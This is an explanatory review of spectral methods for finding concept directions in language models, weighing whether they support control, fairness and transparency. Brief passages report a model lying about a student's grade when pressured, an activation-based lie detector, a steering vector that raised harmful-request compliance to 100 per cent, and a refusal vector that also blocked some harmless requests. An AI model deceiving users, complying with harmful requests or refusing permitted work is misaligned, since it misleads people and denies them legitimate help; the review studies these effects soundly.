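# Spectral analysis of concept directions in large language models: does it lead to control, fairness and transparency?

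## Concept directions, spectra and the three aims

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, and simple arithmetic on those numbers often recovers properties such as a sentence's tense, language or sentiment. Many researchers describe each such property as a direction in a vector space. Spectral analysis here means arranging the numbers in a matrix and decomposing it into directions ranked by size, to see which directions dominate and whether the same ones dominate throughout the network.

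In *Spectral Principal Paths*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) present a theory of how concept directions pass through a model from input to output. They suggest at the end of their abstract that the theory may have implications for control, fairness and transparency. Their main experiments measure how far the leading direction dominates and how much it turns between one layer and the next. Their conclusion leaves steering and the enforcement of fairness to future work, so other evidence is needed to establish whether the geometry helps with the three aims.

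The models in question are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector. In Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters, that vector has 4,096 entries. A stack of layers then updates the vectors in turn (Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, Qwen 2.5 7B has 28). The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is the hidden state, or activation. Each layer adds something to the hidden state and keeps what was there:

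h(l+1) = h(l) + g(l)

Here g(l) is the layer's own contribution, which depends on h(l) and on the other tokens. The residual connection carries h(l) through unchanged, which gives some reason to expect that directions persist. A small change δ in h(l) becomes roughly (I + Δ)δ one layer later, where I is the identity matrix and Δ comes from g(l). If Δ is small, the change is nearly the same after the layer as before it. How small Δ is in a trained model has to be measured.

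"They accept the offer" and "They accepted the offer" form a matched pair for the concept of past versus present tense because they differ only in tense. For each sentence, we record the model's hidden state at the last token in some layer. Subtracting the present-tense state from the past-tense state gives a difference vector. The subtraction tends to cancel what the sentences share, leaving tense and anything else the change of tense affects in that sentence. The difference vectors from many pairs form the rows of that layer's difference matrix. A concept direction for tense would be a unit vector along which all the rows roughly lie.

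### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that such a vector exists for human concepts generally. In some word embeddings, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*, and results like this made the idea popular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) states the hypothesis for neural networks in general and describes a complication, superposition, in which a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 149 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

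Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the hypothesis precise. They define a concept as any factor that can vary while everything else stays fixed, and specify it with counterfactual pairs, which are output words that differ only in that factor. For the past tense they use 47 pairs, such as (*accept*, *accepted*). Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Tense and capitalisation are causally separable because *accept*, *accepted*, *Accept* and *Accepted* all exist. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, because they cannot vary independently.

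The definition uses two vector spaces. The embedding space contains λ(x), the vector the model computes at its last layer for a context x. The unembedding space contains γ(y), a fixed vector for each possible output word y. The probability that y follows x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Tense has an unembedding representation if, for every verb, the past-tense vector minus the present-tense vector, such as γ(accepted) − γ(accept), is a positive multiple of a single vector γ_W. It has an embedding representation if there is a vector λ_W such that, whenever one context makes the past tense more probable than a second context does and the two agree on every causally separable concept, the first context's λ vector minus the second's is a positive multiple of λ_W.

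The log-odds of *accepted* against *accept* equal λ(x)·(γ(accepted) − γ(accept)), because the normalising constant of the probabilities cancels. This is a positive multiple of λ(x)·γ_W, so the unembedding direction can be used to read tense from the context. Park and colleagues also prove that adding a multiple of λ_W to λ(x) raises the odds of the past tense without changing the odds of any separable concept, so the embedding direction can be used for steering.

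The two directions can differ, so in ordinary geometry the vector that reads a concept best may be a poor one to steer with. Suppose γ_W is (1, 0) for tense and the corresponding vector for capitalisation is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the scores for past tense and capitals by 1 each. To change tense alone, the steering direction must be perpendicular to (1, 1), which makes it a multiple of (1, −1). Park and colleagues solve this by defining an inner product under which separable concepts are perpendicular. They estimate it from the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors and show that the two representations are the same under it. In Llama 2 7B, the word pairs for 26 of 27 concepts aligned clearly better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part, as in (bus, seats).

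All of this concerns the last layer, where the model uses λ(x) to score the output words. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues object to later work that cites the theorems as if they covered those layers. The objection matters for any theory about how directions pass from layer to layer, since the theorems don't apply to most layers.

Authors also mean different things by "linear". Tian and colleagues repeat the definition by pairs, but in their introduction they describe the hypothesis as the claim that concepts become nearly linearly separable as depth increases. That claim is weaker, because a flat boundary may divide past-tense from present-tense states even when the individual difference vectors point in different directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the two as linear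 representation (the activations store features linearly) and linear accessibility (a linear decoder can recover them). *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) presents, alongside the reading about single directions, another that takes linearity in the mathematical sense, so that two features together have the sum of their vectors and a feature at double strength has double the vector. Steering by adding larger and larger multiples of a direction relies on something like this.

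In the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all or the vast majority this way. He thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form speculative. Lee and colleagues have since listed several counterexamples to the strong form, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

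The weak form has the opposite problem, because hardly any result could refute it. Finding a direction for tense is no evidence of a direction for honesty, and a result from one model may not hold in another. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. Their best illustration is a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes (simple classifiers that take hidden states as input) told black stones from white with an accuracy of only 62 to 75 per cent. When the concept was redefined as "my stone" against "your stone", probes on the same model reached 99 per cent. The strong form is more than anyone needs in practice, since someone who wants to control honesty needs honesty to be among the concepts that the weak form covers.

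### Singular values and the mean difference

Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a candidate for the single direction that best represents the rows of a difference matrix D. It finds the unit vector v₁ that makes Dv₁ longest, and that length is the largest singular value, σ₁. Each entry of Dv₁ is the projection of one difference vector onto v₁, so v₁ is the direction that maximizes the sum of the squared projections. Repeating the procedure among the directions perpendicular to v₁ gives v₂ and σ₂, and so on. The vector v₁ is called the leading right singular vector of D, and the sequence of leading vectors across the model's layers is the spectral principal path.

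Suppose there are two matched pairs in two dimensions, with difference vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The squared projections sum to 9 + 9 = 18 along the first axis and 1 + 1 = 2 along the second. No other direction gives more than 18 or less than 2. The singular values are the square roots of these sums, about 4.24 and 1.41. The leading direction is (1, 0), and the spectral gap is 3 as a ratio or about 2.83 as a difference. If the pairs differ in tense, putting the verb in the past moves both representations three units in the same direction along the first axis and one unit in opposite directions along the second.

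The usual way to build a steering vector is simpler. One averages the difference vectors, which here gives (3, 0), or (1, 0) at unit length. The mean-difference direction and the leading singular direction agree. But change the vectors to (1, 3) and (1, −3). The singular values are again 4.24 and 1.41 and the ratio is again 3, yet the leading direction is now (0, 1), while the mean is (1, 0), at a right angle to it. The general rule is that DᵀD, divided by the number of pairs M, splits into two parts:

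DᵀD / M = m mᵀ + C

Here m is the mean difference and C is the covariance of the difference vectors around it. The leading direction aligns with m when m is long compared with the scatter in C, but otherwise it may align with the scatter. A large spectral gap therefore shows that one direction dominates, but not whether the difference vectors point the same way along it.

The mean can also mislead, because the responses of single pairs can be large and still cancel in the average, as the threes just did. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) points this out while applying steering to a network that generates particle-physics data. Still, the mean is popular for a good reason. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that of all the constant vectors that could be added to the states lacking a concept, the mean difference brings them closest, in average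 squared distance, to their partners that have it. The mean also doesn't require pairs. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) computes it as the average activation over one set of prompts minus the average over another. Shuffling the partners at random would leave the mean unchanged but would generally change the singular values of the difference matrix.

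Much confusion comes from whether the mean is subtracted first. Principal component analysis (PCA), the most familiar spectral method, normally subtracts it before finding the leading direction. Subtracting the mean from (3, 1) and (3, −1) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the leading direction changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Im and Li describe the extreme case, in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The mean of the differences then recovers that vector perfectly, while PCA finds no leading direction because the differences have no variance. Their criticism is sound for centred PCA, but it does not apply to the uncentred decomposition that Tian and colleagues define, which in the same case returns the shared vector up to its sign.

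Both kinds are in use. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers one variant that runs PCA on the difference vectors and another that first subtracts the midpoint of each pair from its two states. The midpoint variant is algebraically equivalent to the uncentred decomposition of the difference matrix. Neither variant determines which end of the direction means "past", because v and −v fit equally well. *EasySteer* chooses the sign by checking which side the positive examples fall on, on average.

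### Four matrices

"The principal direction" means little until someone names the matrix. The literature on concept directions analyses the spectra of at least four.

| Matrix | Contents | What its leading direction picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Difference matrix | Difference vectors of many matched pairs at one layer | The largest overall difference between paired inputs |
| Activation covariance | Spread of the hidden states of many inputs at one layer | The largest variation among the inputs, whatever its cause |
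| Unembedding covariance | Spread of the output vectors of the whole vocabulary | The largest variation among words, regardless of context |
| Layer Jacobian | Derivatives of one layer's output with respect to its input | The small change that the layer amplifies most |

Only the difference matrix is constructed around a concept; the activation covariance can be tied to one only through the choice of inputs. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into actions, selects inputs that strongly activate one concept and suppress the others. It proves that, given a spectral gap, the leading eigenvector approaches the concept's direction as the number of inputs grows. The proof assumes that the covariance consists of one strong component along the concept plus noise, so it shows how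 well the dominant direction can be estimated but not that this direction represents the concept. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) restricts the covariance to neighbourhoods of similar activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and finds that variation inside a neighbourhood often separates a single attribute. Neither result justifies interpreting the leading direction of all activations as a concept.

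A result about one of these matrices does not necessarily hold for another. For example, *Concepts Whisper* (2026) locates concept directions within the spectrum of the unembedding covariance. Directions made by subtracting one word's output vector from another's concentrate at the high-variance end, while directions for concepts in the model's activations concentrate at the low-variance end. The result for activations holds whether the directions are extracted with the difference of means, a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns a dictionary of features from activations).

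The Jacobian and the difference matrix can also have different leading directions. For example, a layer that leaves the first coordinate unchanged and doubles the second has a Jacobian with leading direction (0, 1). It maps the difference vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) to (3, 2) and (3, −2), whose leading direction is still (1, 0), though the gap ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. A second layer of the same kind produces (3, 4) and (3, −4), whose leading direction is (0, 1). Tian and colleagues use both matrices. Their stability theorem is about the difference matrix, but they apply it in a derivation that decomposes the Jacobians, which requires a separate argument.

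### Reading, steering and erasing, and what would count as success

A direction v can be used to read, steer or erase a concept. Reading means projecting a hidden state h onto v and using the result as a score for the concept. If the concept is past tense, a high score means the sentence is probably in the past tense. Steering means replacing h with h + αv while the model runs, where α is the strength, to try to make *accepted* more likely than *accept*. Erasing means editing h so that the score no longer carries any information about the concept, most simply by subtracting the component of h along v.

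Success at one aim does not guarantee success at the others. A direction may predict tense accurately even if later layers don't use it, in which case neither steering along it nor erasing it changes the model's output. Removing one component may also leave tense perfectly predictable from the rest, so the usual standard for concept erasure is that no linear predictor can recover the concept afterwards. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) therefore treat identifying a concept and controlling behaviour as separate steps, and recommend steering to check whether the first step found something that affects the output.

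Each of the three aims has to be tested on the model's behaviour, because no singular value or angle between layers can show that it has been met. An intervention gives control if it produces the intended change on most inputs and changes little else. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering helps on average for many behaviours but has no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. The average can hide these failures. For example, if a vector shifts the model's preference by +3 on four inputs and by −0.5 on six, the mean shift is +0.9, even though the vector shifted most inputs the wrong way. Ideally, separable concepts would not change at all, as the theorem of Park and colleagues describes. In practice, strong steering can also degrade the text as a whole, so the test should also measure fluency and general ability.

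A concept direction improves fairness if editing along it reduces differences in outcome between groups. Suppose a model that screens job applications recommends men more often than equally qualified women. Editing along a direction for gender or fairness helps if it narrows the gap in recommendation rates. A high score on a "fairness" direction doesn't show that the gap has narrowed, because the score measures activations rather than outcomes. Tian and colleagues show that such scores drop at biased wording in a vision-language model's output, but they warn that a model may still handle a concept in a biased way even if the concept is linearly separable.

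Transparency is the hardest of the three aims to test, because a readout can be accurate and still mislead. It must correctly describe what the model computes. Park and colleagues illustrate the standard worry with an example. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect French could also pick up maleness. The probe would still be accurate on similar texts, but its label would be partly wrong. So a readout for tense should still work on sentences that break the usual link between tense and its correlates, such as the word *yesterday*, and a change along the direction should alter the output as expected for a change in tense.

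## The case for principal directions as a means of control

The practical case for leading directions came before the theory. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed studying and controlling a network through patterns across its activations rather than individual neurons or the small circuits they form. For each concept, they took the first principal component of a set of activation differences, which they called a reading vector, and used it to monitor models and change their output. Tian and colleagues try to explain why such vectors exist and why they should persist from layer to layer. If both are right, a few dozen example pairs are enough to find a direction that persists from the model's input to its output, and anyone with access to the activations can measure them or shift them along it.

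### Reading vectors

Zou and colleagues find a direction for a concept such as utility (roughly, how desirable a situation is) by putting short scenarios into a prompt that asks the model to consider the amount of the concept in each one. They record the hidden state at the last token. For a behaviour such as honesty, they use two versions of a prompt, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be dishonest, and record the states throughout the response. They then subtract the states in pairs, scale the differences to unit length and run PCA on them. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough. By default, they use labels only to choose the layer and the sign of the direction.

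PCA subtracts the mean, which could remove the direction that the differences share. But Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every second difference for behaviours, and often pair the scenarios at random for concepts. The differences therefore point both ways, and their shared part largely cancels in the mean. For the earlier difference vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), reversing the second gives (3, 1) and (−3, 1), whose mean is (0, 1). Subtracting that mean leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so PCA returns (1, 0), as the uncentred decomposition did without the reversal. A reading vector is therefore nearly the same as the leading direction of Tian and colleagues, apart from the scaling to unit length.

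The honesty vector was over 90 per cent accurate at distinguishing held-out examples in which the model was told to be honest from those in which it was told to be dishonest. Zou and colleagues then tried scenarios without such instructions that give the model a reason to lie. In one, a student has secretly thrown out the teacher's gradebook and must report a grade. The model first gives the true grade, a D−, but answers B+ when the user adds that the student must not get a bad grade. A lie detector that sums the honesty scores of the 20 middle layers, with the sign reversed, gave the second answer a higher score. It also gave high scores where the model was only writing about lying, as in the phrase "too high that it would raise suspicion", so a high score doesn't always indicate a lie. These are single examples, and Zou and colleagues leave a comprehensive evaluation to future research.

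Zou and colleagues have firmer numbers for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32.3 per cent accuracy when the answer with the highest probability counted as their choice. Choosing the answer with the highest score on a truthfulness vector raised this to between 56.8 and 60.7 per cent, depending on the examples used to find the vector. They conclude that the models often represent the truth while giving a false answer. Asking the models to describe in words how truthful each answer was gave 47.2 per cent, so some of the gain doesn't require activations.

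In a test of control, subtracting the honesty vector from the activations made a model say that the world's highest mountain is in the United States, when it would otherwise have named Mount Everest. Adding the vector made the model give a true answer even though the prompt asked for a lie. On TruthfulQA, reading vectors raised accuracy modestly, from 31.0 to 34.1 per cent in the 7B model and from 35.9 to 42.4 per cent in the 13B model.

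The gain of 18.1 percentage points that Zou and colleagues report in their introduction comes from a different method, the contrast vector, which brought the 13B model to 54.0 per cent. A contrast vector is the difference between the activations that the same input produces under two opposite instructions. The method uses no principal direction, and it computes a new vector for every input, which more than triples the computation required. Zou and colleagues suggest that reading vectors are weaker because they shift the activations in the same direction for every input.

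The best evidence that reading vectors can control a model comes from an experiment on memorized text, because it includes a random baseline and a check for side effects. Llama 2 13B received the beginnings of more than 100 famous quotations and completed 89.3 per cent of them word for word. Subtracting a memorization vector derived from other quotations reduced this to 47.6 per cent, and subtracting one derived from the opening lines of famous books reduced it to 37.9 per cent. Vectors with randomly shuffled entries left it above 85 per cent. The model's accuracy in dating historical events fell only from 97.2 to 96.2 per cent, so the intervention seems to have affected recitation much more than general knowledge.

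Adding a reading vector can also change behaviour it was not meant to change. Adding a happiness vector to the 13B chat model raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 100 per cent. Another experiment used a vector to make Vicuna 13B, a chat model, more sensitive to harmful instructions. Under an automated attack, this raised its refusal rate for harmful requests from 16 to 81 per cent, but without an attack it lowered its rate of compliance with harmless requests from 94 to 86 per cent. A conditional version, which strengthens whichever side of the direction the state is already on, lowered that rate slightly less, to 88 per cent.

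Zou and colleagues also offer the earliest evidence on fairness in this report. They derived a bias vector from pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical statements about race, and subtracted it while Llama 2 13B chat described patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. This reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned a woman from 97 to 55 per cent, and the share that mentioned a black woman from 60 to 13 per cent. Although the pairs were about race, the vector also stopped the model from linking the pronoun "she" to the nurse in an example sentence. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a single, more general representation of bias. The result is striking, but it comes from one disease and a few illustrations.

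Zou and colleagues compared five ways of finding a direction for utility by testing whether the direction predicts the concept, whether adding it changes the output, and whether removing it reduces accuracy. Logistic regression, a standard supervised classifier, gave the direction that predicted best, but adding it barely changed the output. The leading direction from PCA did well on all three tests without labels, and the mean difference, which needs labels, did best overall. PCA was run on the activations rather than on difference vectors, so it used the activation covariance. The comparison supports using leading directions when labels are missing, but gives no reason to prefer them to the mean difference when labels are available.

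Some runs also did much worse than average when there were far fewer examples than dimensions, because the first component had picked up superficial features that happened to vary in the sample. Wehner and colleagues, who surveyed more than 130 papers, are nevertheless optimistic about representation engineering as a whole. The methods need few examples, add almost no computation when a model runs, and can be switched on or off for each request. In the published comparisons they collected, these methods tended to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. The survey still lists reliability, robustness to unfamiliar inputs and the control of several concepts at once as open problems. It covers many ways of finding a representation, so these advantages aren't specific to principal directions.

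### A concept direction in the input

Zou and colleagues justified their choice of the first component mainly by its results. Tian and colleagues want a reason for it, and begin with the vectors that enter the first layer. Their input-space linearity hypothesis is that the vector for token i has the form

x_i = μ_i + c α_i v_in

Here μ_i is the part of the token's vector unrelated to the concept. The number c is +1 or −1, depending on which side of the concept the text falls on, and α_i measures how strongly the token expresses the concept. The direction v_in is the same for all tokens. In "They accepted the offer", α_i would be large for *accepted* and close to zero for the other words. Changing the verb to *accept* turns c from +1 to −1 and moves that token's vector by 2α_i v_in.

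Analogies between word embeddings, such as the one involving *king* and *queen*, make the hypothesis plausible for simple properties of words. It is less obvious for honesty or fairness, which a text can convey without any single word expressing them. Tian and colleagues acknowledge in the first version of their paper that their theoretical claims rest on the hypothesis and that it needs further validation.

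The next step explains how the signal gets to the last token, where researchers usually measure it. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For the last token, N, it takes a weighted sum of the vectors at all positions, transforms it with a matrix W_V, and adds the result to the vector already there:

h_N = x_N + W_V Σ_i A_{N,i} x_i

The weight A_{N,i} determines how much the last token takes from token i. If we insert the hypothesis and subtract the state for c = −1 from the state for c = +1, all the μ_i cancel and leave

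Δh_N = 2 (α_N I + W_V Σ_i A_{N,i} α_i) v_in

Suppose the last token is *offer*, with α_N = 0, and it gives a weight of 0.25 to the verb, whose α is 1. The difference vector is then 0.5 W_V v_in. In another sentence, where the weight on the verb is 0.1, the difference vector is 0.2 W_V v_in. These vectors differ in length but point the same way, so the second singular value of the difference matrix is zero.

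This is the ideal case, in which the attention weights do not change when the tense changes. If the last token also carries some of the concept, the difference contains a second direction, v_in itself. Real models have many attention heads, each with its own W_V, and each head could add another direction. Tian and colleagues expect the heads to extract similar content from the tokens that carry the concept, so that one direction still dominates by a wide margin. Whether it does has to be measured, because the hypothesis doesn't imply it.

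### Why the leading direction should be stable

From here on, the theory is about the spectral principal path, and the aim is to show that v₁ turns only slightly from one layer's difference matrix to the next. Let d_k be the difference vector of pair k at one layer. At the next layer it is

d_k′ = (J + E_k) d_k + ξ_k

The matrix J is the layer's Jacobian averaged over all pairs, and E_k is the deviation of pair k's Jacobian from that average. The vector ξ_k is the error of the linear approximation. The new difference matrix is therefore the old one transformed by J, plus a remainder and a disturbance that varies with the context.

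Tian and colleagues state two main conditions, a large spectral gap and what they call context incoherence. Each pair's context pushes the leading direction v₁ in its own way, by E_k v₁, and context incoherence means that these pushes do not concentrate along any one line.

The second condition matters because scattered pushes do much less damage. Suppose each push has length 0.5 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. If the pushes all lie along one line, in either direction, their typical size along that line is 0.5. If they scatter evenly over all dimensions, their typical size along any one line is 0.5 divided by the square root of 4,096, or about 0.008. Tian and colleagues prove a version of this for independent pushes with no preferred direction, if there are many more pairs than dimensions. Their own experiments were far from meeting that requirement.

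The stability theorem combines the conditions in one bound:

sin θ ≤ σ₁ (δ + √η + √ζ) / γ′

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | Angle between the leading directions of the difference matrices at two adjacent layers |
| σ₁ | Largest singular value at the earlier layer |
| δ | Sine of the angle through which the average Jacobian J turns v₁ |
| η | Mean squared size of the pushes E_k v₁ along the line where they are strongest |
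| ζ | Squared size of the remainder, relative to σ₁² |
| γ′ | Gap between the first and second singular values at the later layer, as a difference |

The first step of the proof concerns the common matrix J, which is the identity plus the layer's average contribution because of the residual connection. If adding that contribution changes any vector by at most a fraction μ of its length, then δ is at most μ / (1 − μ). With μ = 0.1, J turns the leading direction by at most about 6.4 degrees. The gap after the layer is at least γ(1 − μ) − 2μσ₂, where γ is the gap before it. In the earlier example, with singular values of 4.24 and 1.41, the gap of 2.83 would remain at least about 2.26.

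Tian and colleagues use Wedin's theorem (1972), which limits how far singular vectors can move when a matrix changes, to bound the effect of the context-dependent disturbance and the remainder. Roughly, the most a change can tilt the leading direction is proportional to the size of the change divided by the spectral gap. If σ₁ is 10 and σ₂ is 2, a small disturbance can hardly make another direction dominant, but if σ₂ is 9.9, it easily can. They add this tilt to the turn that J causes, but their proof assumes that the transformed leading direction is the leading direction of the transformed matrix, which is true only in special cases.

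Suppose, for illustration, that δ + √η + √ζ equals 0.1 and that the singular values are the same at both layers. If the first singular value is twice the second, σ₁ / γ′ is 2 and the bound on sin θ is 0.2, so θ is at most about 11.5 degrees. If the first is only 1.1 times the second, σ₁ / γ′ is 11 and the bound is 1.1. The theorem then doesn't restrict the angle, because no sine exceeds 1.

Small turns can still add up over a whole network. A second theorem bounds the total turn by the sum of the turns at each layer. Tian and colleagues give the example of 5.7 degrees per layer, which could add up to 182 degrees over 32 layers, enough to reverse the direction. They argue that the turns are more likely to resemble a random walk, with each one in a roughly independent direction. The expected total would then grow with the square root of the number of layers, reaching about 32 degrees. This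 smaller total is much better for the theory, but it depends on the turns being independent, which the theorem does not prove.

### From a stable path to a linear representation

Stability alone does not establish the linear representation hypothesis, because a direction could persist while other components grew much larger. Tian and colleagues therefore reason by analogy with power iteration, a standard method for finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix. The method repeatedly multiplies an almost arbitrary starting vector by the matrix until the component that the matrix stretches most dominates the rest. If each step multiplies the first coordinate by 1.1 and leaves the second unchanged, (1, 1) becomes roughly (21, 1) after 32 steps, which is less than 3 degrees from the first axis.

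In a transformer, a small change in the input passes through a product of Jacobians, one for each layer. Singular value decomposition splits each Jacobian into pairs of input and output directions, each with a singular value that measures how much the layer stretches a change along the input direction. The product is then a sum over paths, where each path takes one pair from every layer. A path has a large gain if its singular values are large and each layer's output direction lines up with the next layer's input direction. The claim is that one path has a far larger gain than the others, so the concept emerges at the end of the network along a single direction.

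One obvious weakness of the analogy is that power iteration applies the same matrix each time, while every layer of a transformer has a different Jacobian. Stretching a concept's direction in one layer does not help if the next layer stretches a different direction, so the directions have to line up from layer to layer. Tian and colleagues use the stability theorem to address this, although the theorem is about the difference matrix.

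The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, in a theorem about a chain of weight matrices. The theorem assumed that every competing path had a gain of at most ρ⁻ᴸ times that of the concept's path, where ρ is greater than 1 and L is the number of layers. With ρ = 1.1 and 32 layers, each competitor would have less than 5 per cent of the concept path's gain. The proof concludes that, as the depth increases without limit, the hidden state lies almost entirely along the concept's direction and a single boundary classifies every input perfectly. This conclusion is too strong, because a hidden state that lay almost entirely along the direction for tense would contain almost nothing about the language or the subject of the sentence, and the model could not predict the next word.

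The revision also changes the explanation of why concept directions last. In the first version, depth amplifies the concept, and the treatment of residual connections requires the dominant singular values of each layer's own weights to grow large enough during training. In the revision, the input direction is "steadily maintained", and the stability theorem works best when each layer's own contribution is small. The newer explanation fits residual connections better, because preserving a direction requires only that the layers change it little, but it leaves less room for the amplification that the analogy with power iteration depends on.

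The revision also covers attention, using Jacobians to treat a whole layer as approximately linear near a given input. The first version acknowledged that its analysis of a chain of matrices didn't cover the attention mechanism, and relied on measurements to suggest that the same intuition applied. The revision's claims are also more modest. The first version concluded that spectral dominance was enough to guarantee linear separability and that this validated the linear representation hypothesis, while the revision's abstract describes "testable conditions" under which layers preserve a direction.

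### Measurements in four language models

Tian and colleagues tested how stable the path is in Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Wizard-Vicuna 30B. They used 780 pairs of concepts from COCO, a dataset of images of everyday objects and scenes, with 80 samples for each concept. They compared the first two singular values of the difference matrix at each layer, and measured the cosine similarity between the leading directions of adjacent layers. This similarity is 1 if the direction stays the same from one layer to the next and 0 if it turns through a right angle.

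In diverse contexts, the cosines between the leading directions of adjacent layers ranged from 0.785 to 0.881, and the first singular value was 1.59 to 1.83 times the second. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a cosine close to zero, so the leading directions are clearly related. But the cosines correspond to angles of 28 to 38 degrees, several times the 5.7 degrees in the random-walk illustration.

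The values fell when all the prompts began with the same long prefix. This is the more interesting result for the theory, because context incoherence requires the effects of different contexts to scatter, and they are less likely to scatter when the contexts share most of their words. A general tendency of transformers to preserve directions would not by itself explain why the choice of prompts matters. The drop also means that the path depends on the prompts, not only on the model and the concept. Tian and colleagues report an interference ratio of 2.7 to 2.9 as further support for context incoherence.

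They also found that the attention matrices become sparser in deeper layers, which suggests that the model draws on fewer tokens there. In the first version, they wrote that this reduces the spectral gap, which would be a problem for a theory that needs a large one. In the revision, they refer instead to a lower effective rank, meaning that fewer directions account for most of what attention does. This fits the theory better, but a picture of attention weights can't show that the remaining direction corresponds to the concept.

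### From stability to the three aims

Neither Tian and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues set out a full argument from the spectrum of a difference matrix to control, fairness and transparency. The strongest version one can assemble from their work has eight premises:

1. The vectors that enter the first layer carry the concept along one direction.
2. Attention gathers this signal at the last token, so that one direction dominates the difference matrix.
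3. If the spectral gap is large and the contexts are incoherent, the leading direction turns little between adjacent layers.
4. The leading direction represents the concept itself, and not something else that differs between the chosen inputs.
5. Later layers use the hidden state's component along this direction to compute the output.
6. Adding a multiple of the direction changes the concept in the output on most inputs and changes little else.
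7. Harmful biases lie along such directions, so that editing them narrows the differences in outcome between groups.
8. The projection of a hidden state onto the direction correctly describes what the model is computing, under a name that people understand.

The sixth premise would provide control, the seventh fairness and the eighth transparency, but all three depend on the fourth and fifth. Stability strengthens the case for moving from the third premise to the sixth. Suppose we add αv₁ to the hidden state in the middle of the network. If each later layer maps v₁ nearly to itself, most of the addition survives from one layer to the next and reaches the output in a recognisable form. If each layer turned v₁ sharply, the addition would soon become a mixture of other directions, and its effect would be hard to predict. Stability would also simplify monitoring, since scores from different layers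 would measure roughly the same thing.

Tian and colleagues offer theory and measurements for the first three premises. The main support for the later ones comes from Zou and colleagues, whose experiments on memorization and sarcoidosis show changes in behaviour. But those experiments are not evidence that steering works because the direction is stable. Zou and colleagues computed a separate reading vector for each layer, so they would not have needed the direction to stay the same from layer to layer. *Concepts Whisper* also casts some doubt on the fourth premise, because it finds that concept directions in activations concentrate at the low-variance end of the unembedding spectrum.

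Tian and colleagues come closest to the aims themselves in a set of examples from Idefics2 8B, a vision-language model. They gave it a picture and prompts designed to elicit two opposite kinds of description. Following Zou and colleagues, they then projected the hidden state at each token onto a concept direction and coloured the words by their scores. For honesty, the model described the Golden Gate Bridge accurately and then with errors. For fairness, it described a man and a woman working together, first neutrally and then with the man as dominant and the woman as passive. They used an image of the ocean for fearlessness and one of the United States Capitol for power.

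The honesty scores dropped at the false statements, and the fairness scores dropped at the biased wording. Tian and colleagues call this strong evidence that ethical concepts are internally structured and traceable. The results do show that the projections can pick out relevant words. However, the prompts called for an unfair or untruthful description, so the low scores may partly reflect the instruction. A handful of pictures is also too few to estimate how often the score would miss a biased sentence or flag a neutral one.

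Maps of the scores across all layers and tokens showed more varied results. Honesty and fairness followed stable trajectories when the response matched the concept, and more scattered ones when it didn't. Power appeared mainly in later layers, while fearlessness changed in early ones. Tian and colleagues think their framework explains all of this well. The stable trajectories fit it, but the power result fits less well, because a direction that originates in the input and persists through every layer should be visible before the later layers.

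None of these experiments steers a model or measures bias by comparing outcomes between groups. The first version moved quickly from the fairness example to "the potential for fairness-aware interventions". Tian and colleagues leave steering and fairness enforcement to future work, and they warn against using the method as a substitute for auditing a model.

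## The case against a single direction, and the case for conditional use

Steering along a principal direction assumes that one direction per concept works for every input. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single global direction can give dependable control, because concepts overlap inside the model and the overlap affects each input differently. A more moderate view is that directions are useful if practitioners derive them from labelled data, check them before relying on them, and widen them to a subspace when a single direction can't represent a concept.

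### Superposition and the limit of d directions

A space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Suppose that u₁, …, uₙ are perpendicular unit vectors and that some combination c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ equals zero. Taking the dot product with u₁ gives c₁ = 0, and the same works for every other coefficient. So none of the vectors is a combination of the others, and a d-dimensional space can't contain more than d such vectors. If a model's hidden states have 4,096 entries and it stores 5,000 independent concepts as directions, some of those directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

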